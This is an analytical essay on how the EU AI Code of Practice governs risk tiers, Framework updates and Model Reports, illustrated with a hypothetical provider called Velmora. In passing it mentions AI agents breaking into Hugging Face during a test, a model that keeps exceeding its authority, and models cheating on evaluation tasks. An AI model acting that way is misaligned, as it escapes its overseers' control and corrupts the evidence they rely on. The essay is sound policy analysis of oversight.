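Velmora now tests a new model, which solves 6 of the 50 day-long tasks. That is 12%, comfortably under the 20% line for Tier 2. But 50 tasks is a small sample, and the model might have done better on another 50. A common way to allow for this is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result. With a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, its limits are:

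(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 5.6% to 23.8%. The measured score is below the threshold, but the interval's upper bound is above it.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It does not cover under-elicitation, which would push every score down. Suppose Velmora measured 10% for its previous model and outside users later got the same model to 15%. It might therefore assume that its tests understate ability by a factor of 1.5. The new model's 12% becomes 18%, still just under the line. Velmora could also apply the correction to the upper bound:

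| How Velmora reads the score | Result for 6 of 50 | Tier | Most tasks a model can solve and stay out of Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 12% | 1 | 9 |
| As measured, times 1.5 | 18% | 1 | 6 |
| Upper bound | 23.8% | 2 | 4 |
| Upper bound, times 1.5 | 35.7% | 2 | 1 |

The Code doesn't prescribe the interval, the correction or the confidence level. Velmora could defend any of these rows as "appropriate", though the top one would be hard to defend because it includes no margin. The tier is the same in each row, but the score that triggers it ranges from 2 tasks to 10. If the AI Office examined only the 20% line, it would miss most of what determines whether a model reaches the tier.

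Using the upper bound gives providers a reason to run better tests. If Velmora had used 200 tasks and the model had solved the same 12%, the upper bound would have been about 17%, and the model would have stayed in Tier 1 without the correction. A provider that uses only the measured score has no such reason to test more, and might prefer a small test that it can repeat until the model gets a low score.

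Velmora's tier refers to a particular set of 50 tasks, and the model's score of 12% on those tasks is exact. But Velmora drew the line because a model above it might replace a criminal group's missing specialist, and criminals would use the model for other tasks too. The score is therefore uncertain as an estimate of how well the model does day-long hacking work in general. The interval measures this uncertainty as if the tasks were a random sample of such work, but Velmora picked them by hand. If it picked unusually hard ones, the score will be too low, and adding more tasks chosen the same way won't correct it.

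Velmora chooses the upper bound without the correction and treats the model as Tier 2. It can still sell the model, but it has to install the Tier 2 safeguards and allow for their failure. For instance, if 300 hours of testing reveal no way past the access limit, Velmora should not conclude that none exists.

Evidence from after release can help a provider set the margin for its next model. If Velmora's customers regularly got its model to solve tasks it had failed in the laboratory, Velmora could no longer justify leaving out the correction. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests done before release. According to the European Commission, signatories set up the Taskforce to help them apply the Code coherently,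 and the AI Office chairs it.

### Who sets the tolerated level

The main criticism of this system is that providers choose their own risk tolerance. Velmora decided that one major hospital attack in 50 years was tolerable, although patients would suffer the attack and Velmora would earn the revenue. The Code does not require Velmora to consult anyone outside the company about that figure. Measure 1.1, point (2)(d), requires only a description of "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input influences the decision to proceed, so a provider can answer that outside input has no influence.

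Companies have mostly left their risk tolerance vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave almost every provider less than 10% for defining it. The exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, did well because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. No provider documented a process for setting its tolerance.

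The same assessment quotes a policy that sets no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reason given is that the policy's capability levels for this risk are "exploratory". Misalignment overlaps with loss of control, for which the Code requires tiers and a rule for using them, so a signatory could not omit them from its Framework for the same reason. The assessment's scores are for published policies, and the unredacted Frameworks that the AI Office receives may be more specific.

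Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Code relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" and leaves providers to choose and justify their measures. This helps the Code keep up with the technology, but it also invites different readings and makes enforcement harder for a regulator. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare, and that providers don't have to disclose choices, such as what "safe" means or when to stop testing, as decisions.

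Her complaint about disclosure is too broad when applied to signatories, because Measure 4.1 requires them to describe and justify how they determine what is acceptable. Her point about comparison is stronger. If Velmora limits day-long tasks to 20% and a rival promises to prevent "substantial uplift", the Office can't tell from the two Frameworks which company is stricter. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

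The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) defends the system on the grounds that providers define their criteria in advance. They set their own tolerance, but they can't freely adjust it as a release approaches. This is an advantage because a manager who has promised investors a launch in March will find it easier to call a risk acceptable if nobody has written down what "acceptable" means. If the Framework requires vetted customers for a Tier 2 model, the manager has to either vet them or explain the departure.

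But a rule written early can still be lenient. Velmora could have decided two years ahead that a Tier 2 model needs only a warning in its terms of use, then followed that rule and still put hospitals at risk. CSET's defence also depends on how easily a provider can rewrite its Framework before a launch. The AI Office's best objection to a lenient rule would come from point (3), since a warning that criminals can ignore doesn't ensure that the risk is acceptable.

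Older safety regimes set acceptable levels of risk more publicly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established standards usually base their criteria on explicit methods for determining tolerable risk, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. For example, 2001 guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as generally intolerable. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

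The British regulator also suggests treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a similar number of deaths to define the harms it covers, but a number of deaths is a risk tolerance only when combined with a limit on how often such an event may happen.

The AI Office could not simply copy the British figures. A chemical plant has decades of accident records and doesn't gain new capabilities after an inspection, while Velmora had to guess how many criminal groups would use its model. These differences are a good reason to be cautious about numbers, but a weaker reason for letting the company decide what risk is acceptable, because a regulator could set the level of harm it will tolerate and let providers estimate how close they are to it.

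### When a rival releases first

Some companies' policies contain a marginal-risk clause, which allows a provider to relax its safeguards if rivals have released similar models without them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

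The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard may prevent little harm once a comparable model is available without it. Suppose a rival publishes a free model that is as good at hacking as Velmora's. All 20 criminal groups can download it, so vetting Velmora's customers prevents few attacks. The vetting can still do harm, because a small hospital's security team may fail the checks and lose a tool it could have used to find flaws in its own systems. A provider that considers only the difference its own release makes would drop the vetting.

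But if every provider reasons this way, the total risk can grow without anyone being responsible for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Each provider compares its model with a baseline that other providers keep raising. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1^10), even though each provider added little. OpenAI avoids this in its biology threshold by comparing models with the tools of 2021. The shortened form of its lowest cyber tier has no fixed date. It includes models that help no more than "public resources", which improve whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

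Two models with similar test scores may also differ in how easily criminals can use them. The rival's free model might need expensive hardware that few criminal groups own, while Velmora's runs in a browser for €20 a month. In that case, Velmora's vetting would still stop most criminal groups.

Both sides can find support in the Code's wording. A provider has to determine whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Velmora could argue that an attack that would have happened anyway doesn't stem from its model. It could add that Measure 3.1 lists rival models' capabilities among the things a provider might study. The AI Office could reply that if a criminal uses Velmora's model to attack a hospital, the harm stems from that model, even if the criminal could have used something else.

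The Code's security exemption favours the Office's side. Commitment 6, which covers security, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. The logic is that nobody gains much from stealing a model if a better one is free. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, contains no equivalent exemption, which suggests that the drafters did not intend a rival's release to excuse a provider from filtering or vetting.

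CADE reports that at the Taskforce meeting in July, the AI Office told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Providers can therefore use these clauses, but not merely because a competitor has launched a model. CADE doesn't say what counts as exceptional. Several companies release stronger models every few months, so if any rival's launch qualified, providers could soon rely on the clauses almost routinely.

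It is also unclear how far the Office's position binds anyone. Signatories recognise that they should interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, but a remark in a meeting may not count as guidance. The chairs who drafted the chapter had asked for something firmer, recommending in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that the Office keep adding to the Code by explaining how to comply as circumstances change.

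Until it does, a provider that wants a marginal-risk clause has to write the conditions itself. Velmora's clause applies only to a rival's model that the same criminal groups can get and afford, and only after Velmora has tested that model on Velmora's own 50 tasks. Velmora must also show that the safeguard it wants to drop no longer prevents a meaningful number of attacks. It then has to recalculate the risk to hospitals with the rival's model included, and it can't use the clause to raise the limit of one major attack in 50 years.

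## When the criteria must be fixed and how they can be changed

The Code does not require a provider to set its criteria before it evaluates a model. It has two deadlines for the Framework, and neither refers to testing. CSET nevertheless defends the Code partly on the grounds that the risk tiers are "defined preemptively".

### A calendar for Velmora's first model

Measure 1.1 requires a provider to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. Under Measure 1.4, the provider then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the Framework's full text.

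Suppose Velmora is training its first model above the computation threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027, and plans to test the model in May and release it on 1 June:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Velmora notifies the Commission |
| 29 March | Four weeks after notification: last day to confirm the Framework |
| 5 April | Last day to give the AI Office access, if Velmora confirmed on 29 March |
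| 3 May | Full evaluations begin |
| 18 May | Two weeks before release |
| 28 May | Full evaluations end |
| 1 June | Release |

The two-week limit would be weak protection on its own. It falls on the twelfth of 20 weekdays of testing, so Velmora could see about half of its results before deciding what was acceptable. The four-week limit prevents this. Velmora has to confirm its criteria five weeks before the full evaluations begin, and the AI Office has had a copy for four weeks when they start.

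The four-week limit comes first whenever more than six weeks separate the notification from the release. This will usually be the case for a provider's first large model, because the provider tends to notify well before training and testing end. CSET is therefore right about Velmora's first model, but only because the notification comes early.

The deadline could come late. If Velmora had planned a smaller run and extended it in April, it might notify the Commission on 26 April. Four weeks later is 24 May, so the deadline would be 18 May, in the middle of testing.

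Even with an early deadline, the provider may already know something about the model. The Code requires lighter tests during training, and by 29 March Velmora may have tried its 50 hacking tasks, each a day long, on a half-trained version. If that version solved four of them, Velmora could guess that the finished model would come close to the Tier 2 line of ten, and Velmora could still move the line.

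### Later models inherit the Framework

In September 2027, Velmora notifies the Commission of a second model, which it plans to release in December. It confirmed its Framework in March, so it has already met both deadlines. If it wants looser criteria for the second model, it can update the Framework at any time that autumn.

Established developers release new models often and nearly always have a Framework already, so the four-week limit mainly constrains newcomers. For the companies with the most capable models, the constraint comes almost entirely from the rules for updating it.

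The deadline could also be read more strictly, to require that the version of the Framework a provider applies to a model be at least two weeks old when that model goes on sale. The chapter's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose supports this reading. However, the deadline appears in the Measure on creating a Framework, while updates have their own Measure, 1.3, which sets no minimum period between an update and a release.

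### Changing the rule after seeing the results

Suppose Velmora's first model gets its score of 6 out of 50 on 28 May 2027, the last day of testing. The upper bound puts the model in Tier 2, so Velmora would have to vet customers and pay for 300 hours of testing, and it would miss its launch date. A manager suggests using 1.5 times the measured score instead, which would put the model in Tier 1 and let Velmora launch on time.

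The problem with the proposed rule is that the manager chose it after seeing which answer it would give. The rule itself isn't absurd, and Velmora could have chosen it in March.

The Code does not expressly forbid the change, and banning all late changes would be a mistake. Tests sometimes show that a criterion is too lenient, and the provider should then tighten it. Some late changes are compulsory. For example, if the model had completed the simulated network attack in May, it would have reached the top tier, and Velmora would have had to add a fourth tier.

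But a provider can't change its criteria for just any reason. Under Measure 1.3, updates are meant to keep the Framework current and "at least state-of-the-art", and a change made to save a launch date serves neither purpose. Velmora would also have to justify again how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. On the stricter reading of the two-week limit, it would have to postpone the launch by ten days, to 11 June, though that is a short delay if vetting customers would take months.

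The Code is best read as leaving late changes possible but making them visible to the AI Office. Whether loosening a criterion late breaks the law depends on the legal force of the provider's own rules.

The change may also become visible too late. If Velmora confirms it on Friday 28 May, the five business days end on 4 June, three days after the release. Velmora has some control over when they start, because each provider's Framework describes how the provider decides that an update is "confirmed".

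Some changes would not appear in the Framework at all. If Velmora's Framework mentions 50 day-long tasks without listing them, Velmora can swap ten of them for harder ones without changing the text. Anthropic made a similar change under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, without first updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were a better test, and they may well have been, but an outsider who had only the policy would not have known which tasks Anthropic was using.

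### What slows a revision down

Every update to a Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog entry that describes how and why the provider changed it. Velmora's entry might read: "Version 1.1, 28 May 2027. Replaced the upper bound with the measured score times 1.5, because the upper bound overstates risk when the sample is small." This could be honest, but it omits that the model had just solved 6 of 50 tasks. The Code doesn't require a provider to record what it knew about its model when it changed the rule, so the AI Office would have to work that out by comparing the date of the update with the dates of the tests.

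The provider must also assess its Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release. Velmora's first assessment is due by 1 June 2028. It must cover adequacy, meaning whether the Framework suits the risks of Velmora's models now and over the following year, and adherence, meaning whether Velmora did what the Framework required. Velmora must list each departure and the reason for it, and write a plan to fix anything that could lead to further departures. The sample Framework by METR (2025) has separate sections for the triggers for an assessment, the assessment's contents and the changelog.

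An assessment can fall due earlier if the provider has reasonable grounds to think that its Framework no longer works or that it has stopped following the Framework. Measure 1.3's examples of such grounds include serious incidents with the provider's own models "or similar models". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other signatories with comparable agents therefore arguably had to check whether they would have caught the danger using their own criteria.

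Anthropic published a review of its own adherence in October 2024, before the Code existed. Besides the changed autonomy tasks, it found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the policy's safety buffer. It judged that all of these posed minimal risk. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The argument is fair, but it means a review of adherence can lead to a less strict rule.

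A provider can also avoid a bad review by changing the rule first. If Velmora adopts the manager's proposal on 28 May and sells the model as Tier 1 on 1 June, it has followed the Framework then in force, so it has no departure to list. Measure 1.4 may not help, because it gives the AI Office access to the Framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessments.

Forecasts also make it harder for Velmora to justify changing its criteria after a result. Under Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), it has to forecast when one of its models will first go beyond Tier 1. In March 2027, it might estimate a 60% chance that the model it is training will reach Tier 2 and a 95% chance that one of its models will do so by the end of 2028. If the model reached Tier 2 two months later, Velmora could hardly claim that it was surprised and had no time to prepare the vetting. The AI Office could also ask why Velmora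 found fault with its rule only after getting the result it had predicted.

A provider can weaken this constraint by forecasting a low probability or a very wide range of dates. A wrong forecast is not in itself a breach, and under the chapter's preamble the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. Repeated errors are harder to excuse. If Velmora gives each of four models a 10% chance of reaching a new tier and all four do, the probability of that result was 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000, if the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent. Samwald and colleagues also ask providers to use "best efforts" to collect information for these forecasts after release, so a provider should be learning from its errors.

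### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had the same temptation as Velmora's manager. A trial of a heart drug might measure 20 outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If the drug does nothing, and each outcome independently has a 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success for an ineffective drug more often than not. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter the main outcome in a public register before they enrol the first patient, so readers can later check whether the published article reports the same one.

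Velmora considered only four ways to read its score, but even these do not all give the same tier. A provider that chooses its method after seeing the score can therefore pick one that gives the tier it wants.

Some evidence suggests that preregistration works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the main American register opened, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over the same decades, including the treatments that the new drugs were compared with, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

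Researchers often switch outcomes anyway. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared 147 properly registered trials with the published articles and found discrepancies in the main outcome in 46 of them, or 31%. They could assess the effect of the discrepancy in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

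A dated record makes switching detectable, but someone has to compare the versions and someone has to act on the result. Goldacre's team could make the comparison from outside because trial registers are public. Outsiders can also compare versions of the safety policies that AI companies publish, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests scoring successive versions to track whether practices improve or regress. Only the AI Office is sure to have every version of the Framework that a signatory files under the Code, so probably nobody else will compare them if it doesn't.

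Unlike a trial, a Framework has no end date, so a provider that could never update its criteria might be testing its 2030 models on tasks from 2027. A sensible compromise would be to freeze the criteria for each model when its full evaluations begin and apply any later change only to the next model, unless the change makes the criteria stricter.

The Code doesn't require such a freeze, but a provider can adopt one, since its Framework has to describe how it will make updates. Velmora adopts one in its March Framework, so in May it rejects the manager's proposal, keeps the model in Tier 2 and misses the launch date. It could have removed the freeze along with the upper bound, but it would have had to explain both changes in the changelog.

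### Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a company can loosen its rules in public. Since 2023, the policy had committed Anthropic to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

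Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the new policy with the old one. The main changes are:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Implied that Anthropic would pause until it had adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause |
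| Safeguards for future models | Specified for two levels beyond current capabilities | Specified for the next level only |
| Protection against theft by foreign states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Lower threshold: replaces an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Single threshold: fits two years of AI progress into one |
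| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Cyber operations | Under "active assessment", with no formal threshold | Removed |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It will still delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

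Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post on the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need. It cited the research organisation RAND, which found in a report that the highest level of security against theft is "currently not possible". It also complained that governments had moved slowly.

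Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory study to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

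This last reason is a better argument for a wide safety margin than for dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic had already handled the ambiguity by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it reports that they were affordable. The argument from competition better explains the change, because a margin doesn't help a company that can't build the required safeguard.

Williams and Freund give another reason, which applies equally to the Code. When crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive, as Velmora's manager did, not to declare the threshold crossed.

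They worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A report that admits a high risk but justifies the release will attract less scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies and cite Anthropic as precedent. Anthropic also still largely sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

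On balance, though, they came to view the update more favourably. The old promise had an escape clause in a footnote, which by the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. That view is reasonable for a voluntary policy but would be worrying in a regulator, who needs the promise to hold even when it is hard to keep.

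The rewrite was public, but the changelog describes it in less detail than version 2.0, whose changes it listed one by one. The entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post for the reasons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for why nuclear, radiological and cyber risks were removed. A signatory that removed a risk from its Framework without giving a reason would not meet Measure 1.3, which requires the changelog to describe how and why the Framework was changed.

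Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate. This doesn't restore the old promise, since Anthropic could pause even without a policy.

Anthropic could make these changes because the scaling policy is voluntary. For regulators, it has the Frontier Compliance Framework, which its February post links to both the EU's Code and SB 53. When Anthropic announced this framework in December 2025, it said the framework covered cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. Its transparency page, updated in July 2026, also lists harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026), so Anthropic seems to have added the last of the Code's four specified risks between those dates. The voluntary policy no longer covers cyber offence,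 but the compliance framework does, and it still has a system of capability tiers.

In describing its compliance framework, Anthropic mentions tiers and safeguards but no promise to pause. Signatories make that promise under Measure 4.2 of the Code, which allows them to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable and makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Anthropic could still loosen its definition of "acceptable", perhaps with a marginal-risk clause, but it would have to log the change and show it to the AI Office. It can't remove the condition in Measure 4.2 by rewriting its own framework, the way it removed the pledge from its scaling policy.

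## Applying the criteria to a model and reporting to the AI Office

Because Velmora refused to change its criteria in May 2027, its first model remains in Tier 2, and the company has none of the safeguards its Framework requires for that tier. Velmora estimates that selling the model without safeguards would lead to ten times as many hospital attacks as it tolerates. It therefore can't determine that the risk is acceptable, and under Measure 4.2 it can't go ahead.

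### Deciding whether to release

Velmora could release everything except the model's hacking functions, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Velmora could also sell the model only to customers it trusts. A legal commentary published by Mondaq says that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected partners, and likens this to the staged access that the Code suggests.

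Velmora instead postpones the launch to 1 September and spends the summer on its Tier 2 safeguards. After 140 hours, one of its hired testers finds that a vetted customer can lend its login to anyone. Velmora closes the gap and restarts the 300 hours, because the testers must fail against the same limit that real customers will face. It also returns to the start of the four-step cycle and adds a scenario in which criminals rent a hospital supplier's account.

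Measure 4.2 also applies to a company's internal use of a model, although Gardhouse and colleagues summarise it as a duty to restrict or refrain from deployment. Before Velmora's engineers can use the model to write code over the summer, Velmora has to determine that the risk of this use is acceptable.

A provider may also have to shelve a model. Suppose a later Velmora model keeps exceeding its authority in internal tests, and no safeguard the company tries makes the risk acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, Velmora couldn't release the model or let its own staff keep using it.

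The AI Office may learn little about such a decision, because a provider owes it a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. A shelved model may never have one. The report on an earlier model might contain a hint, since it must describe in general terms how the provider's more advanced models may differ. The Office therefore gets much more information about models that providers considered safe enough to market than about those they had concerns about.

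### Giving reasons for the decision

By late August, Velmora's testers have spent 300 hours trying to get past the access limit without success. Velmora has also hired people to submit 100 applications under false identities, and its vetting team approved three of them. The company concludes that the risk is now acceptable and must explain why in the Model Report.

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision. For cyber offence, Velmora's entry might look like this in outline:

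> **1. Why the risk is acceptable**
>
> - The model solved 6 of 50 day-long hacking tasks. With a margin for chance, its score could be as high as 23.8%, so we treat it as Tier 2.
> - Without safeguards, 20 criminal groups, each with a 1% chance per year of a major attack on a hospital, would cause one attack every five years.
> - Our vetting approved 3 of 100 false applications. With the same margin, the true rate could be as high as 8.5%, which would let in 1.7 of the 20 groups and lead to one attack every 59 years. Our limit is one every 50 years.
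> - Testers spent 300 hours failing to get around the access limit, and an outside firm reviewed our security.
>
> **2. When this would no longer hold**
>
> - We assumed each criminal group applies once. Our estimate would no longer hold if groups applied repeatedly under new identities.
> - The model would move to Tier 3, which we do not sell, if it completed our simulated network attack in any of ten runs, for example with better tools.
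>
> **3. How we decided**
>
> The head of research proposed the release, and the chief risk officer, who has no product responsibilities, approved it. We shortened login sessions because of an external evaluator's findings. No government advised us.

A reader can find weak points even in this short outline. For example, if each group applied five times and had a 3% chance each time, about 14% of the groups would get in, and Velmora should expect one attack every 35 years. That rate would exceed its limit, even without a margin for chance. Velmora was right to list repeated applications as a condition, and it should check its vetting records for them.

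The AI Office would probably object to the 1% figure too. Velmora also considered 5%, at which the same safeguards would allow an attack about every 12 years. Velmora needs to explain why it used 1%, and it should add evidence for a higher figure to its list of conditions.

A condition is useful only if the provider can tell when it has occurred. Velmora can check its two conditions by searching its records for repeat applicants and rerunning the network attack whenever new tools appear. A condition such as "the model proves more dangerous than expected" could void any justification, but Velmora couldn't use it to decide what to monitor or when to act.

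### Letting a reader check the evidence

Measure 7.3 requires a provider to submit all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, so Velmora can't report only the tests that support its case. It must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores.

The report also has to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability. Velmora's figures are one attack every 59 years with safeguards and one every five years at full ability. The comparison shows how much the release depends on vetting, and therefore how much harm could result if vetting failed.

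The provider needs separate evidence for its safeguards, and has to describe their limitations and name the attackers its security is designed to stop. Velmora's Framework refers vaguely to "an organised criminal group". The Code's glossary describes outside attackers more exactly, as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Velmora could adopt that description, and a security firm could then test against it.

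Samwald and colleagues also require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. Velmora's 50 day-long tasks produce 50 transcripts, six of them successes. A random sample of five would include no successes about 51% of the time. If the model had cheated on two tasks, the sample would miss both about 81% of the time.

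The provider must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, which would cover cheating that Velmora had noticed. The Office would have to ask for more samples to find cheating that Velmora had missed. Twenty samples would still miss both cases about 36% of the time, so the Office might reasonably ask for all 50.

### Bringing in outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own testers. A provider doesn't need external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified.

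A provider could abuse the exception for a failed search for evaluators by offering terms that none would accept. The Code makes this harder by requiring adequate access, information and time, and by suggesting at least 20 business days of testing for most risks. A provider that offered only three days with a heavily restricted version of the model would not have searched seriously. The provider also has to justify the exception in its Model Report and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

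The Code's example of a search for evaluators is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. To have evaluators ready for its tests on 3 May, Velmora would have needed to open the call by 5 April, or earlier to leave time to read the applications.

It is also hard to say who counts as independent. The Code rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but somebody has to pay for the tests. A firm that earns 60% of its income from Velmora might be more reluctant to report bad results than one that earns 2%, because losing the contract would hurt it more.

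The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. Some participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The report gives only the Office's current views, so providers can't yet treat the scoring system as settled.

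Measure 7.4 requires the provider to attach any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over what they publish, and the provider doesn't have to endorse their findings. If an evaluator thinks Velmora's access limit is weak, the AI Office should be able to read the criticism in the evaluator's own words.

### Filing the report and keeping it current

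The Model Report has several deadlines, most of which run from the release:

| Event | What the provider owes | Velmora's date |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market | 1 September 2027 |
| Release with a delayed report | An interim report without delay, and the full report up to 15 business days later | 22 September 2027 |
| Six months after the last report | An update, if the model is among the provider's most capable | 1 March 2028 |
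| Deliberate change to the model that undermines the justification | A new assessment and an updated report before the change reaches the market | Before the change |
| Other grounds that undermine the justification | An updated report within "a reasonable amount of time" | No fixed date |
| Confirmation of any update | Access within five business days | Depends on the update |

A provider can delay the full report only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. The Office could therefore have Velmora's argument for up to three weeks without the evidence for it. That may be tolerable for a model that Velmora can switch off, but it would be far worse for one that anyone can download, because the provider can't recall the copies.

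A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A change in the model's "affordances" also counts as a change to the model, so giving it access to a new tool could rule out the first exception.

Between scheduled updates, Measure 7.6 requires a new report when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. If a provider had justified releasing a model partly by arguing that its agents stay within the limits of their task, a break-in like this by that model would undermine the argument. It would also raise doubts about the provider's tests, since an agent that attacks the systems around a test may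 not show how well it can do the task.

Incidents with "a similar model" also count, as they do for Framework assessments. If Velmora relied on the same type of test environment to contain comparable agents, it would have to check whether its own justification still held. If it did, Velmora would not need to update its report, however much news coverage the incident received.

Under the Code, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, but longer to update the Model Report. The AI Office could therefore know about a breach for weeks before learning whether the provider still considers the model acceptable. Measure 4.2 applies in the meantime, so the provider may have to restrict or withdraw the model before it finishes updating the report.

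Each update needs a changelog, as Framework updates do. In the changelog of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 25 June that it had corrected the misalignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. By September, it was describing the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Readers need the reason for each change to tell a corrected drafting error from a new judgement of the risk.

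### The lighter route for similar models

If Velmora released a cheaper version of its model that was worse at everything, a second set of external evaluations would probably reveal little. Appendix 2 therefore lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model" rather than repeat every test for every small variation. The reference model is usually one whose risks the provider has fully assessed and found acceptable, and whose Model Report the AI Office has received.

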